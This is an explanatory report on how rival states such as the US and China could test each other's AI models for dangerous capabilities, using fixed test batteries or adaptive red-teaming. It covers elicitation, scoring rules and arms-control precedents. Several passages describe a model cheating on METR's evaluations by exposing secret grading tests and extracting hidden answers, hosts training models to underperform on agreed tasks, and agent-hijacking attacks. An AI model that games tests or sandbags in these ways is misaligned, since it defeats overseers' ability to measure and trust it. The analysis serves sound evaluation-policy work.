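# Fixed and adaptive tests of AI capability between rival states

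## What the two kinds of test are and why rival states disagree about them

Governments and AI developers test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. So far they have done this within one country or between friendly countries. Two rival states that agreed to keep their AI systems below some level of danger would face a harder task, because each would want to test the other's models. They could use a list of test methods agreed in advance, or let the testers improvise. There is no public record of either kind of test between rivals, so claims about how such a test would go rest on reasoning about incentives, evaluations between friendly countries and the history of arms inspections.

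Suppose two states, each with strong AI developers, agree that no model may complete cyber-attack tasks that take a skilled person more than 8 hours. One such task might be to start from an employee's laptop on a mock company network and copy a marked file from a server several machines away, which would take a specialist a day or two. One state has finished a new model but not released it, and the other sends a team to test it. The first state is the host, and the second state, or its team, is the tester. They may well swap roles the next year.

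The red line is the level of capability that the agreement forbids. The two states can't observe a model's capability directly, so they also need a trigger, which is the test score at which they treat the red line as crossed. Suppose they assemble 40 tasks that each take skilled people longer than 8 hours, and set the trigger at 20 tasks solved. The host may then release a model that solves 19 tasks but not one that solves 20. More cautious states would set the trigger lower, to allow for whatever the test misses.

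### Why the score depends on the tester's effort

A trained model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers, and whoever holds the weights can run the model and train it further. What the model achieves depends a good deal on the people using it. Elicitation is the testers' term for getting a model to do the most it can, and it takes four main forms.

The easiest method is prompting, which means choosing the words that go into the model. A tester can simply state the task, or can add a worked example and advice on what to look for first. Wording also matters because developers train many models to refuse requests for help with hacking, and a model may refuse one phrasing and carry out another. A low score can therefore reflect refusal rather than inability.

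The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work through long tasks. A model on its own only produces text, so it cannot start the task on the mock company network without a scaffold. The scaffold runs the commands that the model writes, feeds back the results and keeps notes once the record is too long for the model to take in at once.

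Testers can also give the model repeated attempts at a task and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Finally, they can fine-tune the model, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples, such as a few hundred records of successful break-ins. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a tester needs either a copy of them or the host's help. It can teach the model new techniques and remove its trained refusals.

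Repeated attempts are the easiest of these to quantify. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance of success and fifty give 92%. To apply this to the 40 tasks, we can assume for illustration that the model has a 30% chance of success per attempt on 10 tasks, a 5% chance on 20, and no chance on the last 10.

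| Attempts per task | Expected share of the 40 tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 10 | 44.4% |
| 13 | 49.1% |
| 14 | 50.4% |
| 50 | 71.2% |

The model's weights are the same in every row. On average, a tester who stops at thirteen attempts would report that the host has kept the agreement, while one who makes fourteen would report a breach. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that misreads a network once tends to misread it the same way again, so the score would climb more slowly than the table shows. Retries alone cannot take this model past 75%, because ten of the tasks stay out of its reach. Any further gain has to come from a better scaffold or from fine-tuning, and there is no formula for how much those would add.

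The clause about 8 hours doesn't specify how many attempts are allowed, and each side has a decent argument about what the number should be. The tester can point out that an attacker needs only one success and that computer time for another try is cheap. The host can reply that a dozen failed break-ins set off alarms, so a model that gets in on the fourteenth try has not really completed the task. The tester can answer that an attacker may rehearse on a copy of the network first, or spread the fourteen tries over fourteen different victims.

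Rival states disagree more sharply about fine-tuning. The host can argue that a model with extra training in hacking is a different model, made by the tester, and that the agreement covers only what the host built. But the host has the weights and can do the same training after the testers leave, and its own use of the model is a large part of what its rival fears. The tester's argument is stronger, up to a point. With enough further training, almost any strong model might exceed the agreed limit, so a rule that allowed unlimited fine-tuning in tests would forbid nearly all of them. The two states would have to specify how much fine-tuning effort counts.

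So a dispute about methods is also a dispute about whether the model crossed the line. If the tester reports that the model completed 22 of 40 tasks and the host, using its own routine setup, reports 4, both may have counted honestly. The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability a given test draws out of a model and what the best available effort would draw out. Neither state knows the size of this gap at the time of the test, because neither has seen the best available effort.

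### The fixed battery and adaptive red-teaming

A fixed battery settles how much effort counts by listing the tasks, elicitation methods, budgets and scoring rules, which both states agree on before the test and do not change while it runs. In the example, it would specify the 40 tasks, the exact prompts, one named scaffold, ten attempts per task, a limit on computing for each attempt and a short program that checks whether the marked file has arrived. It might also rule out fine-tuning.

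The case for the fixed battery is that its result can hold up even if the two states don't trust each other. A finding against the host could keep an expensive model off the market or out of the host's own military, so the host will look for any reason to reject it. With a fixed battery, the host can rerun every step and should get close to the same number. It cannot claim that the tester rigged the prompts, since its own officials approved them. The tester reveals nothing new during the test, because the host has already seen every method on the list. The drawback is that the battery can understate what a persistent attacker could do. In the table above, the model scores 44% at ten attempts per task and passes, but an attacker who made fifty attempts per task would have a tool that solves 71%.

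Adaptive red-teaming is open-ended, and the tester chooses each method based on what the model has just done. For example, the model might reach the third machine on the mock network and then stall because it has lost track of the passwords it found earlier. The team adds a file where it can store them. On the next run, the model reaches the server but locks itself out by guessing too fast, so the team tells it to slow down, and it then succeeds. Nobody could have listed those two fixes six months earlier, because the team learned they were needed by testing this particular model.

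The argument for adaptive testing is that the two states drew the red line because they worry about what a determined attacker could do with the model, and determined attackers adapt. A test that forbids the tester to adapt does not measure what such an attacker could do. Its result may be close to the right answer, but the two states could not tell that from the test itself.

Adaptive testing also has drawbacks, though they are small between allies. When a developer invites an allied government's experts to attack its model, it wants to learn how the attacks worked so that it can repair the weakness. A rival host would want to learn this too, but the tester would then be giving away know-how about getting more out of AI systems. If the tester instead keeps its method secret and announces that the model crossed the line, the host has only the word of a rival that gains if the model never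 ships.

These incentives allow only a rough guess at which test each state would favor. A state hosting a test would probably prefer the fixed battery, which it can prepare for and check. As tester, it would want more freedom. If the roles alternate, these preferences partly cancel, and relative skill matters more. The state with better testers would find more by improvising, but it would also have more to lose by letting the other side watch. The state with weaker testers would have its models searched harder, but it would get to watch a better team at work. Either state could therefore favor either kind of test.

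### Where the US-China talks stand

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are the obvious candidates for such an agreement. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI and began a new series of talks in September 2026. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue within their existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent chaired it, as reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN.

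President Trump and President Xi then met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical accounts from the two governments. In the American account, the purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The Chinese account uses "AI" instead. Neither passage mentions testing.

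Bessent raised testing on 10 November, in a New York speech ahead of the next Trump-Xi meeting. He said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries. The incident channel was not yet working. Six days after the speech, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials still relied mostly on direct contact between senior figures.

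Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week, and on 20 November Trump told reporters in Washington that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", though in September he had been reluctant to add any. He gave no date and did not say what the guardrails would contain or how they would apply in the two countries, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), which carries an NPR report. Bessent separately told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. This agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It also concerns how armies use AI, not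 how capable a model may be.

By late November 2026 the two governments had not announced a joint test of any model or published a shared red line or a common list of test methods. UDN reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November, and officials expected Trump and Xi to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Analysts who follow the talks expect few binding limits. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He said this before Trump's remark about guardrails, but neither government has since published anything that contradicts him. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, gave one reason at a Council on Foreign Relations panel. He said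 the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation awkward.

Even the modest agenda raises the same questions as the 8-hour example. Before the November round, the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss") that the two sides must first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, since no later coordination can work without a shared definition. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, made a similar point to VOA about the incident channel. Each government would first need its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He also thought the channel would last only if it protected sensitive information. A threshold for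 incidents is easier to write than one for capability, because an incident has already happened, whereas a capability threshold must also specify the effort behind the score.

The two states may be able to start without access to each other's models. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next"), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, proposes that the next topic be what developers must do before they release a system. Under such rules, each government could test its own companies' models and share the results. Neither would have to reveal secret methods, but each would have to trust the other's results.

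Bessent's exchange of best practices is closer to the fixed kind of test. Each side would show its methods before any model was up for testing, and would presumably share only those it was willing to give up.

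## How a fixed, jointly agreed test battery works

Two rival states that choose a fixed battery have to write down everything the tester will do before the tester sees the model. Friendly countries and independent testers have already written most of the procedures they would need, though for their own use. The broadest is *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States but not China. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarised a checklist it wrote for its own staff. METR (2024), an American non-profit that measures AI capabilities, laid out a test from practice runs to final score in an example protocol. Its companion guidelines (2024) describe how hard testers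 should try before they record a failure.

| Template | What it fixes | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| International Network, best practice | The records to keep: test items, prompts, settings, scoring, number of trials, model version | Which tests to run, the value of each setting, what the result means |
| UK AISI, elicitation protocol | A baseline, a stated type of analysis, a pilot study, a common reporting format | The more creative side of prompting and scaffold building |
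| METR, example protocol | Separate practice and final tasks, a minimum budget, a rule for repeat runs, a formula for the score | The score at which to act |
| METR, elicitation guidelines | Which failures to repair, and when to stop | Which kind of failure a given one is |

The Network's document doesn't cover red-teaming, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task step by step. All of these templates suit testers and developers who both want an accurate score. The host of a red-line test wants a low score, so some of the templates' advice fails there.

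### The model and the tasks

The battery has to specify exactly which model is being tested. The Network asks testers to record the model version, the company that serves it, the version of the test code and every setting, because the same model can perform differently from one provider to the next. One cause is quantisation, storing the weights at lower precision to save computing. The Network suggests running a few practice items and comparing the results with published scores. For an unreleased model, the only scores are those the host chooses to supply, so this check would give a rival little assurance.

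If a test battery does not specify which version of a model to test, the host state can submit an early or weakened copy and release a different one. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that getting the correct model is one of the main difficulties in evaluating another state's AI. They propose confirming that the tested weights match those the host later uses, though they doubt that existing chips could protect this comparison against a determined state.

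The two states must also agree on whether the model may refuse tasks during testing. If the rules don't cover this, the host can submit a model that declines every hacking task and so scores near zero whatever its ability. For METR's (2026) tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the American developer OpenAI gave METR access to both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards.

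The Network warns that a model may score too high if its training included the test questions, and advises keeping questions or answers private. The host of a red-line test is instead tempted to make its model score too low, a problem that friendly testers seldom face. Because the host has approved all 40 tasks, it can train the model to fail them while leaving the underlying ability intact. METR's 2024 guidelines raise this possibility and recommend active elicitation as a defence, but a fixed battery allows it only on the agreed tasks. METR also suggests trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Before signing anything, two states could build such a model together and check whether their battery uncovers the ability.

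The states could also agree on the design of each task, then draw lots on the day of the test to set details such as the layout of the mock network and the location of the marked file. The host would then gain little by training the model to fail on one particular network, but it could still train the model to do badly at break-ins in general.

Each task also needs evidence that it can be solved and that it takes skilled people more than eight hours. In the Network's third joint exercise, testers from the UK, Australia and the EU ran two open models on two public sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and Intercode. The models met faults in the test machines on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The tasks could still be solved by other routes, but AISI thought the faults might have lowered the scores. A host benefits from faults that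 lower its model's score, so it has no reason to point them out. A sensible battery would therefore have specialists from both states complete every task on the final test machines while being timed. Otherwise the host could dispute a bad result by claiming that a good specialist needs only six hours for the tasks its model solved.

### Methods, scaffold and budget

Elicitation is the hardest part to put in writing. UK AISI calls it part science and part craft. Its checklist has fairly firm rules for the experimental side, and requires researchers to report both successful and failed ideas so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. For the more intuitive side, AISI relies on norms that its staff keep developing in a working group. Rival testers have no such shared group, and a tester could hardly hold a host to norms that keep changing.

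METR comes closer to a rule for which failures testers should fix. Testers practise on one set of tasks, measure on another, and sort each failure by how easily more work would fix it. A "spurious" failure is unrelated to ability and has a simple fix, as when the scaffold cuts off the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds. Testers fix these even during the final test. A "real" failure, such as a mistake about a difficult technical point, has no obvious fix, so testers work on it using the practice tasks but leave it unfixed in the final test. "Tradeoffs" are habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others, such as checking each step so carefully that the budget runs out. Testers may treat a tradeoff as spurious, or try to fix it on the practice tasks and then leave it unfixed in the final test.

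Practice ends when testers have repaired every spurious failure and have dealt with either all the major kinds of failure or the five most important ones. An outsider can then read the records of the failed runs and check how the testers sorted the failures. METR has not run a full evaluation this way and describes its recommendations as reasoned guesses.

Rival states would dispute which failures the tester may repair. If a model on a mock network uses its whole budget double-checking passwords, the tester will want to correct the habit and the host will want the failure to stand. The states could avoid most such arguments by permitting only two repairs: rerunning a test after a crash and restoring instructions that the scaffold cut off. Some failures that a competent attacker would fix in an afternoon would then count in the host's favour.

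Practice also uses up tasks. The Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, tuning prompts and settings on 70 to 80% of the items and keeping 20 to 30% for the final result. For 40 final tasks, the two states would need roughly 90 to 160 more for practice. Each would have to take a person over 8 hours to complete, and specialists from both sides would have to check it. Producing these practice tasks is probably the most work in building a serious battery. Without them, the states must either write the prompts without trying them on the model, or tune them on the final tasks and no longer know whether the score reflects ability or prompts that happen to suit those tasks.

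The choice of scaffold matters because the best one usually belongs to the host. METR's guidelines call for the best available scaffold, and METR expects AI developers to have much better ones than it publishes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, its own harness. A rival host would have no reason to do the same. If the battery doesn't specify a scaffold, the host can offer a poor one, and the tester can bring one built for the model, which amounts to adaptive testing. A public scaffold that both sides can inspect is the obvious compromise.

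In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, on the third joint exercise, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that removing one of the models' two main tools lowered success only slightly, since the models found ways around the gap. But the models used far more computing. Without the tool for running Python programs, one model used 13 times as many tokens (words or parts of words) on the Intercode tasks, and the other used 120 times as many. If a battery set a tight computing budget, leaving out a tool that seemed unimportant could therefore lower a model's score.

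Prompt wording also affected scores. One model solved 67.5% of Intercode tasks on average with the plain prompt and 62% with a prompt that asked it to reason in steps. Three years ago most testers would have expected the second prompt to help, so a committee that wrote prompts from general experience could easily have chosen it.

The participants started from a common baseline of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt and a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. AISI warns that this may not hold for more capable models, and recommends running a comparable model first and setting the limit beyond the point where more tokens stop helping. Rivals could do this with an open model that each can run at home. METR's example protocol instead sets a computing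 budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person for the task. If a specialist earns $100 an hour, a 10-hour task would get at least $2,000 of computing. A battery needs to specify the budget because it can change the result, as section 1's table of repeated attempts showed.

The exercise also shows why a battery should record settings in numbers. AISI's summary states that one model's accuracy fell as the temperature rose while the other was largely unaffected. The full report by Seah and colleagues reverses the two models. Between friendly states this is an editing slip, but if it appeared in a treaty annex, each state would cite the version that suited it.

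### The scoring rule

The two states need to agree first on what counts as solving a task, because the other numbers mean little until they do. The simplest rule is a program that checks for the marked file. Where no program can check the answer, testers often use a second AI model as judge, but these judges can be unreliable. On tasks about fraud and leaks of private information, Seah and colleagues found that two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases about whether the tested model had behaved safely.

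Human judges also disagree. The Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) ran a joint test of how AI agents handle private data, partly because people's different opinions about a task and its context had made earlier scores inconsistent. Rivals would do better to choose only tasks that a program can score, although the Network points out that testers who insist on automatic scoring drift towards testing abilities that are easy to score.

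The rule must also specify how to combine several attempts at a task into one result. On Intercode, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so for 39. These tasks count in full if the battery accepts any success, but only in part if it averages the attempts. The scores for about half the test therefore depend on a choice that a short treaty clause could easily omit.

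A model can also produce the right answer by a forbidden route. The clearest measured case is METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test had more than 100 coding tasks, the longest of which would take a person a full day. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task rules out as cheating, and it caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested on its own harness. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

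| How METR counts the cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The model and its runs are identical in all three rows. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors. A rival tester would have little reason to accept scores supplied by the host.

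Suppose two states had set their red line at a horizon of 24 hours and had not mentioned cheating. The host would count the cheating runs as failures and report 11.3 hours, while the tester would report 71 hours or more. The host could fairly argue that a model which reads the answer has not done the task. But in a hacking test, the tester could fairly reply that finding hidden files on a machine meant to conceal them is close to the skill the agreement forbids.

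Excluding the cheating runs is probably the worst choice, even though it sounds neutral. It left METR with no data on several of the most important long tasks, which is why the interval in that row is so wide. A better rule might be to close the loophole and rerun the task with both sides' technicians present and, on hacking tasks, to count a second break-in as a success. The battery would also have to specify how testers look for cheating and the exact wording of the instructions, since METR believes that wording affects how often a model cheats.

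### From score to verdict

The test also needs a rule for when to stop. Without one, the host would stop after a good round and the tester would ask for another after every pass. METR's example protocol covers a developer that wants to be 95% confident that its model is below a threshold. If the 95% confidence interval still includes the threshold after one round, the developer must either rerun all the tasks until the interval falls below the threshold or treat the model as above it. The protocol requires a statistical correction for repeated rounds, because a team that stops at the first good result will sometimes pass by luck.

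METR's rule makes the trigger much stricter than it looks. In the example from section 1, the host breaches the agreement if its model solves 20 of 40 tasks, or 50%. If the 40 tasks are a sample of all such tasks and the model solves 15, the textbook 95% interval runs from about 22% to 53%. That range extends above 50%, so the model would not pass. It would pass if it solved 13. At 14 the upper end is 49.8% with the textbook method and 50.5% with Wilson's, a common alternative, so the battery would have to specify the formula. Running the same 40 tasks again would not reduce the uncertainty much, because much of it comes from having only 40 tasks.

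How a limit is written can matter as much as how high it is set. METR's 2024 protocol groups tasks into seven levels, each with tasks about four times as long as the level below. It adds up a model's average success rate at each level to get a total, *L*, and converts that into a time horizon in hours with the formula *H* = 4^*L* / 60. One of METR's illustrative models does nearly all tasks that take up to an hour, 85% of those that take 1 to 4 hours, 70% of those that take 4 to 16 hours and none that take longer. Its *L* is 4.47, which gives a horizon of 8.2 hours, so it would breach a limit that two states had set at an 8-hour horizon. But suppose they had set the limit at solving 20 out of 40 tasks longer than 8 hours, and half of those tasks took more than 16 hours. The model would then be expected to solve at most about 14 and would stay under the limit.

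Both states should know who may change the battery, and when. METR warned in 2024 that developers who update their tests after crossing a threshold will face intense pressure to build new ones that give the answer they want. A rival host would face the same pressure with more at stake. If either state can amend the battery alone, it will do so after an unwelcome score. If every correction needs both states' approval, the host can block the repair of a faulty task that its model fails. The states could freeze the content from the first run to the verdict, let a small joint technical team fix only a specified list of faults, and leave substantive changes to scheduled revisions between tests.

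The templates help least with reaching a verdict, and the Network's document leaves out the interpretation of results. Reaching and publishing a verdict can require considerable goodwill, as METR's arrangement with OpenAI shows. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could lawfully have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public facts. Rivals who agree on a battery would need to specify that the host cannot withhold the score and that crossing the trigger brings the agreed consequence without a further vote.

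### Why the design gives little away

Both states see every method on the list, so a state that knows a much better way of getting hacking skill out of a model will usually leave it off. Judging from these incentives, the list ends up containing methods that both already use, along with any that one of them no longer minds sharing. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible view from a general survey of the risks in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, which found that shared protocols are one of the areas that may suit cooperation between rivals.

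The protection is incomplete. Bucknall and colleagues note that tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers can themselves contain sensitive security information, so a well-made task may teach the other side something even if its prompts are ordinary. Bargaining can also reveal information. For example, a state's strong objection to a limit on fine-tuning suggests that it has found fine-tuning useful.

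METR's guidelines ask testers to declare at the end that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. This check is useful between friendly parties, but a rival tester with a secret method could not sign honestly, and refusing to sign would reveal to the host that such a method exists. A battery for rivals should probably drop the declaration and ask only whether the testers followed the list.

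### Two arms-control precedents

Rival states have agreed on measuring equipment before. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the host could inspect the aircraft before the flight to make sure that it carried no weapons and only the agreed sensors, at resolutions fixed in advance. The host could also insist that the visitors use an aircraft it supplied. The treaty limited ordinary cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, sharp enough to tell a tank from a truck. The visitors proposed the route. An AI test battery could likewise fix the methods and let the tester choose on the day which tasks to run from a large agreed pool. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, so it is more useful as a model for designing a test than for making an agreement last.

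The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is closer to the AI case because it dealt with a threshold. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in a 1974 treaty to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure the size of an explosion. In August and September 1988, each set off a nuclear device at its own test site while a team from the other side took measurements nearby. The main American instrument was a cable in a hole drilled close to the device. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the wave's speed gave the yield. The visitors could check that figure, but they could not examine the device. Instruments that close might also have picked up signals that revealed something of the device's design, so the host had reason to control what they recorded. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms-control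 agreements, and in 1990 the two governments added detailed measurement rules to the 1974 treaty.

Both precedents suggest that rivals can accept a test when each has examined the equipment and knows what it can record. They are weaker evidence that a fixed AI battery would give the right answer. A bomb's yield does not depend on how inventive the measuring team is, whereas a more inventive team can often get better performance from the same AI model.

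## Why a fixed battery understates capability, and by how much

A fixed battery of AI tests mostly errs by underestimating a model's capability, because it shows only what the listed methods draw out, while an attacker can use any method. A faulty measurement of a bomb's yield, by contrast, can be too high or too low.

### The lower-bound argument

A method here means a complete recipe for working with a model, including the prompts, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the computing budget. Let *S*(*e*) be the share of the battery's tasks that the model solves on average when someone uses method *e*. Let *A* be the set of all methods that an attacker could afford, and *B* the shorter list in the battery. The model's true capability *C* and the battery's reading *R* are then:

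*C* = the highest *S*(*e*) for any *e* in *A*

*R* = the highest *S*(*e*) for any *e* in *B*

Every method in *B* is also in *A*, so an attacker could use whichever method produced *R*. *R* therefore can't be higher than *C*, and the difference *C* − *R* is the elicitation gap. This follows from logic alone, so it applies to rivals as much as to friends. It doesn't give the size of the gap, which would be zero if the best method were in *B*.

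The argument needs a limit on effort, as the fine-tuning rule in section 1 does. Without one, *C* would be close to 100% for almost any strong model. The two states might set the limit at what five engineers could do in a month with $100,000 of computing, and they would probably negotiate it as hard as the red line.

Attackers can also combine methods. Suppose two prompts each solve 18 of the 40 tasks in the running example, with 12 tasks in common. A battery that tests the prompts separately gives each a score of 18, below the trigger of 20, but an attacker who tries both prompts on every task solves 24.

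A single run can also score above *R*, or even above *C*, by luck. Picking the best of several scores biases the result upward. If five methods each had an even chance on every one of the 40 tasks, each would solve 20 on average, but the best of the five would average between 23 and 24. Choosing the method on separate practice tasks, as in section 2, avoids this bias.

A score can also overstate capability if the model memorised the answers or cheated. In July 2026, Britain's AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers can treat a score as a lower bound on capability only after checking for memorisation and cheating.

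### Where the gap comes from

Let *K* be the best score from any affordable method that somebody already knew on the day the two states signed. *K* lies between *R* and *C*, so the gap has two parts:

*C* − *R* = (*K* − *R*) + (*C* − *K*)

*K* − *R* comes from known methods that the states left off the list, perhaps because the methods cost too much to run or because the state that knew them wanted to keep them secret. Even testers with no rival leave methods out. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared earlier cyber assessments. The British and American institutes allowed ten attempts per task when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1. OpenAI counted 12 for o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic counted 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of these assessments let the agent rewrite its own prompt after a failure, which takes one extra call to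 the model.

The part *C* − *K* comes from methods people invent after signing. A battery frozen in January can't include a scaffold someone writes in June. This part is zero on signing day and grows until the states revise the list (see section 8).

A host can widen the gap by training the model against the listed tasks or methods, which lowers *R* but leaves *C* about the same. Section 2 described a host that does this deliberately by teaching its model to fail the 40 tasks, but it can also happen unintentionally. Developers routinely train models to resist known ways around their safeguards, so a fixed list of those methods works less well with each release, even if the underlying ability has not changed.

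Test tasks also become known through use. Testers have to send each question to whoever runs the model, and that operator can keep a copy. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, contrasts this with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose takers have limited memories and seldom spread the questions widely. The paper cites a check in which OpenAI's GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones, presumably because its training data included the older ones.

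Scores usually rise when the questions are known, though the host in section 2 could use known questions to lower them. Truong and colleagues recommend hiding a test's content, such as its questions and answers, while publishing its design, meaning what it measures and the evidence that it does so. They draw on economic models of how people game a known rule, and in most of these models it is better to hide or randomise part of the test. Hiding content is hard to reconcile with a fixed battery between rivals, where the host accepts the result because it has seen everything. Drawing the details of each task by lot, as in section 2, partly resolves this conflict.

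### Two illustrative calculations

The numbers in these two examples are invented. In the first, a model solves a task 5% of the time. The formula from section 1 gives a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a battery that allows ten attempts will record a failure about 60% of the time. An attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that the model can break into only one in ten networks of this type, and succeeds half the time on those. Its average success rate per attempt is still 5%. But the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds on a randomly chosen network is only about 10%, and it is about the same for ten attempts. A battery that tries each network once would give an average score of about 5% in either case, so it can't distinguish between them.

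The attacker must also recognise success. Wei and colleagues point out that this is usually easy in hacking, where an intruder can see that a system has granted access or that a coded message has become readable. Someone who asks a model for a way to make a dangerous chemical gets no such signal. One of 100 answers may be correct, but finding it could take 100 laboratory tests. The 99.4% figure therefore applies much better to break-ins on a rehearsal copy of a network than to weapons advice.

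In the second example, the gap grows over time. Suppose that on signing day a model tested with full effort can do tasks 1.5 times as long as the battery measures, and that this factor grows 1.5-fold each year. A model that the battery measures at 4 hours on signing day can do tasks of 6 hours, which is under the 8-hour line. A year later the factor is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so a model with the same 4-hour result can do tasks of 9 hours. A 4-hour result starts to correspond to more than 8 hours after about eight and a half months, but the battery's results would not show this.

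Nobody has measured either of the 1.5s. Published comparisons mostly report gaps in percentage points of tasks solved, which don't convert into hours, but they do show that worryingly large gaps occur.

### What testers have measured

All of the measurements come from developers, academics and friendly governments. The closest to a battery that a host has prepared for is a set of agent-hijacking tests from January 2025 by the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or file that an AI agent will read, to make the agent do something harmful that its user never asked for.

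CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public framework that simulates office, travel, messaging and banking work. The model resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor had, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the British institute then developed new attacks on a random part of the office tasks and tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

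A list of attacks finalized before that model's release would have missed most of its weakness. The test measured resistance to manipulation rather than hacking ability, so the 70-point gap doesn't apply to a capability battery. But it does show that a good score against known methods may reveal little once a developer has trained against them. A year later, NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, repeated that security tests must keep changing because real attackers adapt their techniques to each target.

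The most recent large gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. A model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reported results for OpenAI's newest flagship model under two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses context management that OpenAI built for the model, which keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it grows too long. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

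| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the stronger set-up, a gap of 37 points. At equal effort, the gap was 36 points at the maximum setting and 80 at the low one. Two states that wrote "Standard harness, medium effort" into an annex would have recorded 39% for a model that could score 98%. The best run on the stronger set-up also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000 for the best Standard run, so a spending cap that allowed the Standard run would have allowed it too.

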